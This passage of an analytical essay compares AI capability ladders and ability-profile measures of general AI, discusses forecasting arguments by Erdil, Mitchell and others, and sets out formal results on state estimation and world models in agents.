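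His examples give good reason to doubt that the levels form a cumulative scale, where passing one level implies passing all the lower ones. An AI system that ran a taxi company but never had a new idea would pass a higher level while failing a lower one.

They are much less effective against the claim that AI usually develops in this order. One thing can come first for practical reasons even when logic doesn't require it. Most homes in rich countries had a landline before anyone living there had a mobile phone, even though mobile phones work without landlines. The arithmetic about the 100 steps is a practical reason for reasoners to come before agents. What is easy for people is also a poor guide to what is easy for AI. Most adults would find it easier to mind a shop for a week than to pass a doctoral exam in chemistry, but language models were doing well on hard science questions before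 anyone would have trusted them with a shop.

This reply works better for some steps than for others. It gives no reason to put agents before innovators, because a new proof might need one good idea rather than several days of reliable work. A usual order can also fail, as it did in many poorer countries where people who had never had a landline went straight to mobile phones. It is also hard to know what order is usual for AI, because AI has only one history and rival companies copy each other. Part of the order may reflect the companies' plans, since a company that works on reasoning before agents will tend to get them in that order.

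### Where "generation" belongs

The ladders differ most over generation, largely because some of their creators mean output by it and others mean new ideas.

| Ladder | Output generation | Idea generation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Level 1 of 5 | Level 4 of 5 |
| Nvidia | Stage 2 of 4 | No stage |
| Powell, 2024 | Level 4 of 7 | Level 7 of 7 |
| Powell, 2026 | Level 4 of 7 | No level |
| Denning and Lewis | No level | Level 5, counting from 0 to 6 |

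OpenAI's and Nvidia's ladders agree if Nvidia's generative stage means producing output. Both then say that AI produced fluent text first and learned to reason and act later, and OpenAI adds that innovation comes after that. If "generation" meant coming up with new ideas, the ladders would contradict each other, because Nvidia would place it before planning and OpenAI after. Similarly, the claim that generation comes after optimisation is true of ideas on Powell's 2024 ladder but false of text.

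Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI avoids this problem by ranking how well and how widely a system performs, whatever the kind of task. Demis Hassabis, the company's head, makes finer divisions by separating creativity itself into grades.

Even Nvidia's generative stage contains several operations. Huang's examples include going from amino acids to proteins and from desired properties to chemicals. If the first means inferring the shape a protein already has, it is closer to state estimation. The second could be idea generation if nobody had thought of the chemical before. Huang also uses "generate the next token" and "predict the next token" interchangeably, and he is right to, because a language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Neither prediction nor output generation can therefore come first in such a model.

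## Measuring breadth and skill without ranking the operations

Ladders place generation at different levels because they rank kinds of task. Several research groups instead list human abilities without ranking them, score AI on each one separately, and report the scores as an ability profile. Most still use numbered levels or percentages, but a higher number means better performance on the same kind of task, not a different kind of task.

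### Google DeepMind's grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Its grid has only two columns for generality, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
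|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People paid to do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
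| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles are relative to people who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with fluent English speakers. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level, but it was at the Emerging level for most other tasks, including mathematics, so it counted as "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people had meant by general AI.

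These levels are cumulative by definition, since anyone who beats 90% of chess players also beats 50% of them. That makes them tidier than OpenAI's levels, but their order follows from the use of percentages, so it isn't a finding about AI.

Morris and colleagues judge "capabilities, not processes", so they rate what a system can do, not how it does it. The grid therefore gives the same rating to a network that copies operators' schedules and an optimiser that produces equally good ones, although Powell puts them on different levels. This avoids arguments about whether a machine really reasons. But an evaluator who has tested both systems only at today's prices won't know that the network will do worse when prices change.

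Morris and colleagues think the order in which AI masters tasks matters, although the grid doesn't show what that order will be. They warn that a system could be dangerous if it became good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. They also treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, and think it might speed up progress in everything else.

The grid's main weakness is that "most cognitive tasks" means little without a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they placed the example systems only approximately, and that placing them accurately would require a standard set of tests.

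### Ten faculties

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

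Perception and generation are therefore at the same level, whereas Nvidia treats them as successive stages. Burnell and colleagues use "generation" to mean producing outputs, which includes how well a system carries out an action but not how well it chooses one. Prediction and optimisation aren't faculties. A system that schedules power plants, for example, would draw on planning, reasoning and problem solving.

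To build a profile, researchers test a system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have learned the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. The researchers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and calculate what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

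The choice of sample makes a big difference. An AI system that was average among tax accountants would outperform nearly everyone in a sample of ordinary adults, so it could be at the 50th percentile by Morris and colleagues' method and the 99th by Burnell and colleagues' method. The latter is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary systems and say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

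Creativity is not one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues explain that people usually call something creative if it is new and good, but that what counts as good is subjective, especially when the thing is unlike anything before it. They add that being new and good may be a feature of intelligent behaviour in general. They would rather test what goes into creativity, such as knowledge, problem solving and the ability to come up with many different ideas.

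The worry about subjective judgments is reasonable for paintings but much less so for theorems, because a program can check a proof. A system might also do well on tests of the skills that go into generating ideas without producing good ideas. For example, it might list fifty uses for a brick, none of which anyone wants. Anyone who wants to track idea generation would have to add a test for it.

### A percentage score for general AI

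Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of research into which test scores go together in people. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that gets all 100 is AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models:

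| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 had a lot of knowledge but scored zero for both vision and hearing, which is a problem for any ladder that puts perception at the bottom. A defender of such a ladder could reply that GPT-4 did perceive text, and Burnell and colleagues count reading typed text as a form of perception.

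In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for these two models, though by the following month OpenAI had far stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, describes an argument about Astra that September. Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Forrester agreed with Huang by its own criteria, but it also said that what Astra learns while working on a task "dies with the run", which suggests that Astra would still do badly on long-term memory storage.

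Hendrycks and colleagues think such a gap matters more than the 10 points it takes off the total. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. An AI system with a total of 90 and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so someone would have to explain the job to it again every day. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

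People with bad memories can use notebooks, and AI developers do something similar when they feed a model a long record of earlier work or let it search for facts it can't recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long records are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Cheaper computing would weaken their argument, unless records can never replace learning from experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so effective workarounds could raise its score.

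### Two systems with the same average

Here are two invented systems, scored out of 100 in four domains:

| System | Knowledge | Reasoning | Vision | Long-term memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Q | 100 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

Suppose that proving a certain theorem requires a score of 90 in knowledge and reasoning, and that working a night shift in a grid control room requires 50 in all four domains. Their averages don't show that Q can prove the theorem but not work the shift, and that P can do the reverse.

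Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to penalise uneven profiles by using a more general kind of average. For n domains with scores sᵢ, it is

Mₚ = ((1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the low scores, and the result approaches the lowest score as p approaches minus infinity. P gets 60 at every value of p. Q gets 60 at p = 1, about 42 at p = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean), 26 at p = −1, and 10 in the limit. Every p below 1 therefore ranks P above Q, which is the right order for the control room but not for the theorem.

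Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 only 24%, compared with 58% for the ordinary average in the version of the scores that Fourati used. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. The geometric mean is then 16%, but it would have been about 40% if Fourati had used 1% instead. Because this summary depends so heavily on an arbitrary number, it is a poor substitute for the profile.

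### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published nine AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, each with five levels. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine might mark general AI. Meeting that standard would require a capable robot, whereas Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills.

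As of November 2024, the OECD's experts put AI at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory. They put it at level 2 for social interaction, manipulation and robotic intelligence, and between 2 and 3 for metacognition. Where good tests didn't exist, they relied on their own judgment.

The OECD doesn't rank the nine abilities, but it orders the levels within each one by difficulty. A rating is supposed to mean that AI can reliably do everything up to that level. Problem solving didn't fit this pattern. Language models could work on problems described in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the OECD thought the kinds of problem they could solve were closer to level 1.

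The creativity scale has a similar difficulty. Winning a video game with an unexpected strategy is an example of level 3 and writing a good wedding speech is an example of level 4, but the speech isn't obviously harder for AI. Level 5 requires a system to choose what to create based on its own goals, so a system that made a revolutionary discovery on request would not reach it. The OECD also thought in 2024 that language models seemed unable to advance human thought, a judgment that is out of date after the new theorems of 2026.

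The OECD planned to update its ratings at the beginning of 2026. In May it published a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, which compares AI's level in the nine abilities with what each job requires. The gap between the two was smallest for office and administrative support, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD stresses that the measure doesn't forecast job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and people's choices.

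### Do human categories fit machines?

These lists mostly come from the study of people, and AI abilities may not group in the same way. The domains in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory reflect which abilities vary together in humans, and separate statistical studies are needed to find out whether the same abilities vary together in AI models. Even the human list is open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues give 3 of their 100 points for producing images and short videos, while Burnell and colleagues describe the direct generation of images as something AI can do and humans can't, and have not yet decided where it belongs in their list.

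Burnell and colleagues accept much of this objection. They think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for AI, and that AI will probably have abilities of its own. They present their list as a starting point. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have. The OECD adds that human abilities change slowly, so a scale based on them should stay useful even as AI tests go out of date.

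I think these replies succeed if the aim is to define general AI. If "general" means able to do what people can do, a list of what people can do is the right checklist, however the machine works. The replies are less convincing as support for the engine analogy. A weak memory holds people back because of how human minds work, and a machine might rely on something else. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical tasks.

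Different checklists can also rate the same system differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares the Levels of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues' score, and AI researcher François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. It concludes that these are "three quantities", not three estimates of the same one. A model could know a great deal but learn slowly, so better data won't necessarily make the ratings agree.

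### What comes next?

Unlike OpenAI's levels, an unordered profile doesn't predict which ability AI will gain next.

Some uses of a profile don't need a prediction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents separately on autonomy, effectiveness, the complexity of their goals, and generality, to help decide what oversight each kind needs. A regulator deciding how closely to supervise a self-driving taxi needs to know what the taxi can do today.

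To forecast progress, the OECD planned to have experts study research plans in 2026 and identify which abilities might soon improve. Hendrycks and colleagues use their profile to list the abilities AI still lacks. In October 2025 they judged a score of 100% unlikely within a year, because AI would first have to learn continually, stop making things up, and overcome other hard problems.

The profile also shows why extrapolating the total would be a mistake. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate, the total would reach 100 around the start of 2029. But 23 of the 43 missing points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.

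Once a model has the maximum score in a domain, the score also can't measure further progress there. GPT-5 already has 10 out of 10 for mathematics, so a later model that proved theorems no human had proved would get the same score.

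## The view that today's kinds of task are a poor guide to tomorrow's

Extrapolating a score can forecast progress only on tasks that somebody already tests. Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks this is a serious limitation, because he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet do. He thinks forecasters keep making the mistake of naming AI after the kind of task that the methods of the time do well, and assuming that future AI will do the same kind of task better and more cheaply. In the 2010s they called AI "prediction machines", and more recently "generative AI". If Erdil is right, a capability ladder partly reflects which methods were popular when someone drew it up.

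Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks that once AI can do a task at a basic level, past progress is often the best guide to how fast it will improve. He objects to extrapolating for tasks that AI fails almost completely, such as most remote office jobs and most work for robots. Scores rarely rise in a straight line, so extending a straight line from scores near zero might wrongly put success centuries away.

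### Tasks that a programmer can specify

Erdil's earliest example is *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. He quotes its statement that computers can do a task only if a programmer can write rules covering "each possible contingency". Language models now do many tasks for which nobody wrote such rules, so he counts the statement as a failed forecast.

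Erdil is unfair to Frey and Osborne. Soon after the passage he quotes, they explain that machine learning was already loosening this limit, and that automation was spreading to any non-routine task with enough data. They also make the same argument as Erdil against earlier writers, pointing out that in 2004 Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine a set of rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, and that six years later Google announced it had made several Toyota Priuses drive themselves.

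Frey and Osborne did expect three bottlenecks to hold for another decade or two:

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots struggled to identify irregular objects in a cluttered room, pick them up, and recover after dropping one.
- **Creative intelligence.** A program could easily produce something new. The hard part was stating what makes a new thing valuable, clearly enough for a program to use.
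- **Social intelligence.** Negotiating, persuading and caring require a system to recognise emotions as they happen, and to have common-sense knowledge that people find hard to put into words.

These bottlenecks strongly affected the results. Frey and Osborne worked with machine learning researchers to judge by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. Scientists, journalists and software engineers came out at low risk of automation.

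Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne conceded that AI could take over many social tasks that people do remotely, and creative work that recombines existing ideas. They thought it might write another Batman plot, but not *The Seventh Seal*. They still expected the bottlenecks to remain without major breakthroughs, and they suspected that language models were already close to their limit, because developers could not find vastly more text to train them on.

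The new theorems of 2026 show that the suspicion about limits was wrong. The forecast about bottlenecks is harder to judge, because its defenders can call reinforcement learning on checked answers a major breakthrough. But Frey and Osborne's explanation has held up well. They asked what an algorithm should optimise for if the goal is something entirely new. In mathematics, it can optimise for proofs that pass a program's check. AI overcame the creative bottleneck early in a field where success is easy to define, as their 2013 account would lead us to expect.

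### Cheap prediction

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb popularised the idea of AI as a prediction machine. They argue in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Digitopoly, 2016) that cheap machine prediction will replace human prediction, as machines replaced human arithmetic, but make human judgment more valuable. A machine might predict how a patient will respond to a treatment, but somebody still has to decide whether the likely benefit is worth the side effects, and people will face more such decisions as predictions get cheaper.

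*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) defines judgment as working out the payoffs, that is, how good or bad each outcome would be. In Powell's terms, this is writing the objective function. In a later paper, Agrawal and colleagues qualified the optimistic part of the argument, concluding that better prediction makes some kinds of judgment more valuable and others less valuable.

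Erdil thinks generative AI overturned this account. From 2012 to 2019 the dominant method was supervised learning, which suits prediction, and then developers moved to training on huge amounts of unlabelled text. Language models still write by predicting the next word, so the label "prediction" remains partly accurate, but it was a mistake to infer from it which tasks AI would do. Someone who heard in 2016 that machines would get much better at prediction might have expected better diagnoses and credit scores, but probably not essays and working computer programs, even though a system that predicts words well enough can produce both. For the same reason, a level called "prediction" on any capability ladder is a poor guide to which tasks AI will do.

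The claim about judgment has lasted better, since OpenAI's research agents still produce very little high-level planning.

### Ng's table

Erdil also reprints a table from a 2016 article by Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, about what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025.

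Ng's article also offered a rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Ng didn't present this as an upper limit, though anyone who read it as one would have ruled out programming. The rule also covered only the near future, and nine years is arguably longer than that. The table is therefore weak evidence about Ng's skill as a forecaster, but it shows how quickly a list of AI's important abilities can go out of date.

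### Acemoglu's growth estimate

Erdil's most recent target is the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain to the whole economy depends on the share of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each. Erdil reconstructs the estimate from four numbers:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of US tasks, by wages, that language models could affect | 20% |
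| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 30% |
| Labour's share of the tasks' total cost | 50% |

Multiplying them gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ 0.0069, or about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil gets 0.8% because he converts the 15% cost saving into a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1 ≈ 17.6% before multiplying. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, so it may not apply to language models.

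The result that Erdil describes as growth in economic output is actually growth in total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. The first draft of Acemoglu's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put this growth at no more than 0.71%. Acemoglu estimates growth in output itself at 1.1% to 1.6%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

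Erdil considers the calculation reasonable for a technology that is just "LLMs, but better". He objects to the first number, the affected share of 20%, because he expects AI to learn many tasks it could not do at all in 2024. If that share rose to 60% and nothing else changed, the gain would triple to about 2.1%.

Acemoglu did consider other tasks, though, and expects some of AI's future effects to come from tasks that are hard to learn, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success. He thinks this makes the gains smaller. Erdil agrees that a clear measure of success makes a task easier to automate, since it lets developers use reinforcement learning. They disagree about how much AI will achieve without such a measure. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs until about 2034, so it is too early to say who is right.

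### Estimating difficulty from the brain

Erdil suggests estimating how hard a task is from the computing power (measured in arithmetic operations), data and algorithms it requires, rather than starting from what AI can do now. If people can do a task, we know it is possible, and the resources the brain uses are an upper limit on those needed.

| Resource | Amount that should be enough | Did developers have it in 2025? |
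|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run the system | 10¹⁵ operations per second | Yes |
| Computing power to train it | 10²⁴ operations | Yes |
| Training data | As much as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning | Yes, for most tasks |
| Learning algorithm | Far under 100 megabytes, and discoverable with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations | No |

The training figure is the brain's estimated speed multiplied by the roughly one billion seconds in 30 years. The algorithm's size comes from the human genome, and the 10⁴⁵ figure comes from physical limits on how much useful computation evolution could have done.

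Erdil then estimates the chance of finding a good enough algorithm by 2030. He assumes the computing power needed for the search is equally likely to be any power of ten between what developers have already used and 10⁴⁵ operations. If they have used 10³⁰, 15 powers of ten remain. He expects the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three, so the chance is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this because the model might be wrong, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

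The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 10⁴⁵ operations. If engineers needed at most 10³⁵, the same calculation would give 3/5, or 60%, before halving. They might well need far fewer operations than evolution did, since they can reason about what to try next, but nobody knows how many fewer. Halving the answer is also a matter of taste. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten raised a similar worry about another such forecast, that if one parameter had come out differently, the forecaster might have adjusted the others until the answer sounded reasonable.

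Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a more basic objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She criticises an earlier report that used the same figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second. She thinks such estimates wrongly assume that intelligence is all in the brain, when human thought also depends on the body and the emotions. This makes Erdil's condition about data look too easy to meet, because a video archive may contain as much information as a child sees, but a child also learns by acting on things, such as by pushing a cup off a table to find out what happens.

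Erdil's method is more useful for predicting which tasks AI will master first. He expects AI to match people earliest where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people highly efficient algorithms, a version of Moravec's paradox. This implies that science should be relatively exposed to AI, although an influential 2023 study had treated a task's need for scientific skill as a sign that it would resist language models. The theorems of 2026 support Erdil's view. However, models' mathematics scores were already rising steeply when he wrote, so extrapolating from them would have led to the same prediction.

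### The first-step fallacy

A much older argument also warns against predicting AI's future from its present successes, but its supporters think forecasters expect too much. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

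Dreyfus later called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that a continuous path leads from early programs to true AI, so that every improvement, however small, brings us closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to thinking that a monkey climbing a tree is on its way to the moon.

Mitchell revived the argument in 2021. People had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as first steps towards much more general AI. She thought the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense. She also criticised Ng's one-second rule as too optimistic, since recognising a face feels easy only because we are unaware of the complicated processing behind it.

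Another of Mitchell's warnings applies directly to capability ladders. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince people that it understood anything. Neutral names would also be better for OpenAI's "Reasoners" and "Innovators" levels, because the company would then have to describe a test for each one.

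Dreyfus's own predictions turned out badly. He put chess, Go and the translation of ordinary language in the two types of activity that he thought required a different sort of computer. Digital computers now do all three well. He had mistaken the limits of hand-written rules for the limits of digital computers. Erdil accuses forecasters of the same kind of mistake, though Dreyfus based his view of AI's future on its failures rather than its successes.

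Some of Mitchell's examples have held up better than others. Deep Blue could only play chess, and today's general-purpose systems do not extend its methods. But OpenAI built ChatGPT on a successor to GPT-3. The policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the original ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but was "clearly 'general'" in a way that earlier AI was not. GPT-3 therefore looks much more like a first step. The first-step argument shows that an early success may not lead to more general systems, but we can't use it to predict which ones will.

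### Has Mitchell changed her mind?

In 2021, Mitchell thought the skills needed for charades were far beyond any AI system. She now credits AI with much more. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she acknowledges AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

She used to object that AI was narrow, but now objects that its abilities are uneven. People who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones, but she argues that this doesn't hold for AI. She describes experiments in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple sums about fruit, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. In 2025 every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the effect may now be smaller.

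She has kept her main conclusion. She argued in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* in August 2026 that AI does not reason like people and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure what it can do. Marcus similarly argues in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good test results do not establish general intelligence, because tests isolate narrow skills from their real-world context.

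### Too late or too early

Both arguments count against the timing claim, that reaching a level helps predict when general AI will arrive. The claim holds only if general AI lies further along the same path and past steps indicate how long the rest will take. Mitchell doubts that there is a single path, and Erdil doubts that past steps indicate the pace, because the next important ability may be one that nobody is measuring.

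A forecaster who ignores Erdil will tend to expect general AI too late, while one who ignores Mitchell will tend to expect it too early. The same person can make both mistakes about different tasks. For example, someone who in 2016 believed several carmakers' promises of self-driving cars by 2020 could easily have failed to foresee software that wrote passable essays in 2022.

For work on a computer, events up to late 2026 mostly support Erdil. The term "generative AI" suggests a machine for making text and pictures, so it would have been a poor guide to agents that do research tasks lasting several days. The comparison to a monkey in a tree also fits less well than it did in 1965 or even 2021, because a single system now handles thousands of kinds of task.

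Mitchell's point about unevenness has held up too. OpenAI's agents can do research, yet they often need human help with longer tasks. It is therefore risky to assume that a model can do everything a person with the same best results could do. This unevenness doesn't show that the path is a dead end, since the gaps might close as models improve.

Evidence from physical work supports the sceptics more. In 2013, Frey and Osborne predicted that truck driving would soon be automated and rated software engineers as fairly safe. Ten years later, they reported that companies had mostly limited self-driving vehicles to structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses, and that language models were already helping programmers write code.

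## Whether the higher operations depend on the lower ones

People who expect AI to master these operations in order often assume that each one needs the one below it. Choosing the best action seems to require predicting what each action will do, and predicting seems to require estimating how things are now. Researchers have proved versions of both claims, but the proofs are about what information a task requires, not the order in which engineers have to build things.

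### Acting without seeing everything

A robot in an office building may not know where it is, because many corridors look alike. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, split the robot's control program into two parts. A state estimator keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state of the world, and a policy chooses an action from that belief. If the robot takes action a and then observes o, its new probability for state s′ is

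b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b is the old belief, T(s, a, s′) is the chance that the action leads from state s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o in s′. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the third of four squares in a row is the goal and the others look identical. The robot is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east, and it goes east 90% of the time and west the other 10%, except that a wall at either end keeps it where it is. If it doesn't see the goal after the move, the formula gives 10% for square 1 and 45% each for squares 2 and 4. The sum in the formula is a prediction of where the move took the robot, so state estimation already uses prediction, even though a ladder of operations would put prediction above state estimation.

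The belief is all the robot needs to remember. It determines the chance of every future observation and the average reward of every plan, so the best action is the same after any two histories that produce the same belief. Remembering only the most likely state isn't enough, as a small game shows.

An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game starts again.

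Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left twice in a row. The first sound raises its belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.50 to 0.85. The second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97. If the belief is b, opening the right-hand door earns 10b − 100(1 − b) on average.

| Sounds from the left | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average result of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
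| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |

The tiger is most likely on the left after one sound and after two, but opening the right-hand door is worth the risk only after two. With only one move left, the agent should listen unless it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, because opening a door has a higher expected reward than listening (−1) only above that level.

Choosing well therefore depends on state estimation, but the estimate also depends on the agent's choices, because it improves only if the agent chooses to listen. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information.

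The agent doesn't have to calculate a belief. They found that the best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, and a simple counter can track that. A lead of two always corresponds to a belief of 0.97, however many sounds it took, so the counter holds the same information as the probabilities. An engineer who already knew the rule could build this agent without a state estimator. But if listening were only 65% accurate, the agent would need a lead of five, so whoever sets the rule has to know how accurate the agent's hearing is or find the right number by trial and error.

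### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about prediction. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. They assume a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the current state and doesn't act randomly. Its goals can have up to n steps in a set order and can include alternatives ("do this or that"). For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is assumed to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

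Under these assumptions, anyone who can see how the agent would act on different goals can calculate a world model from its choices. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle 51-step goals gives an error of at most 0.10. If the agent succeeds half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.14. The error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, even for agents that fail most of the time.

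The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.7 each time a robot pushes it, but we don't know this number. We let the robot choose between two goals: press button A and then have the door open at most k times in 10 pushes, or press button B and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. It should press B when k is 6, for a 65% chance of success, and A when k is 7, for a 62% chance. Because it switches at 7 out of 10, we can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without watching it push the door. A less competent robot might switch a little early or late, which would make the estimate less accurate.

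Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents they had trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. An agent that only tries to reach a certain state in the next step has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether two actions have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.50. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if it always chooses perfectly. So optimising over a single step does not require a world model.

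In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a robot could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Engineers have since trained many "model-free" agents, which have no separate component for predicting the world. The theorem shows that if such an agent gets good enough at long tasks, it will have learned a world model anyway. It doesn't show that the model-free approach fails.

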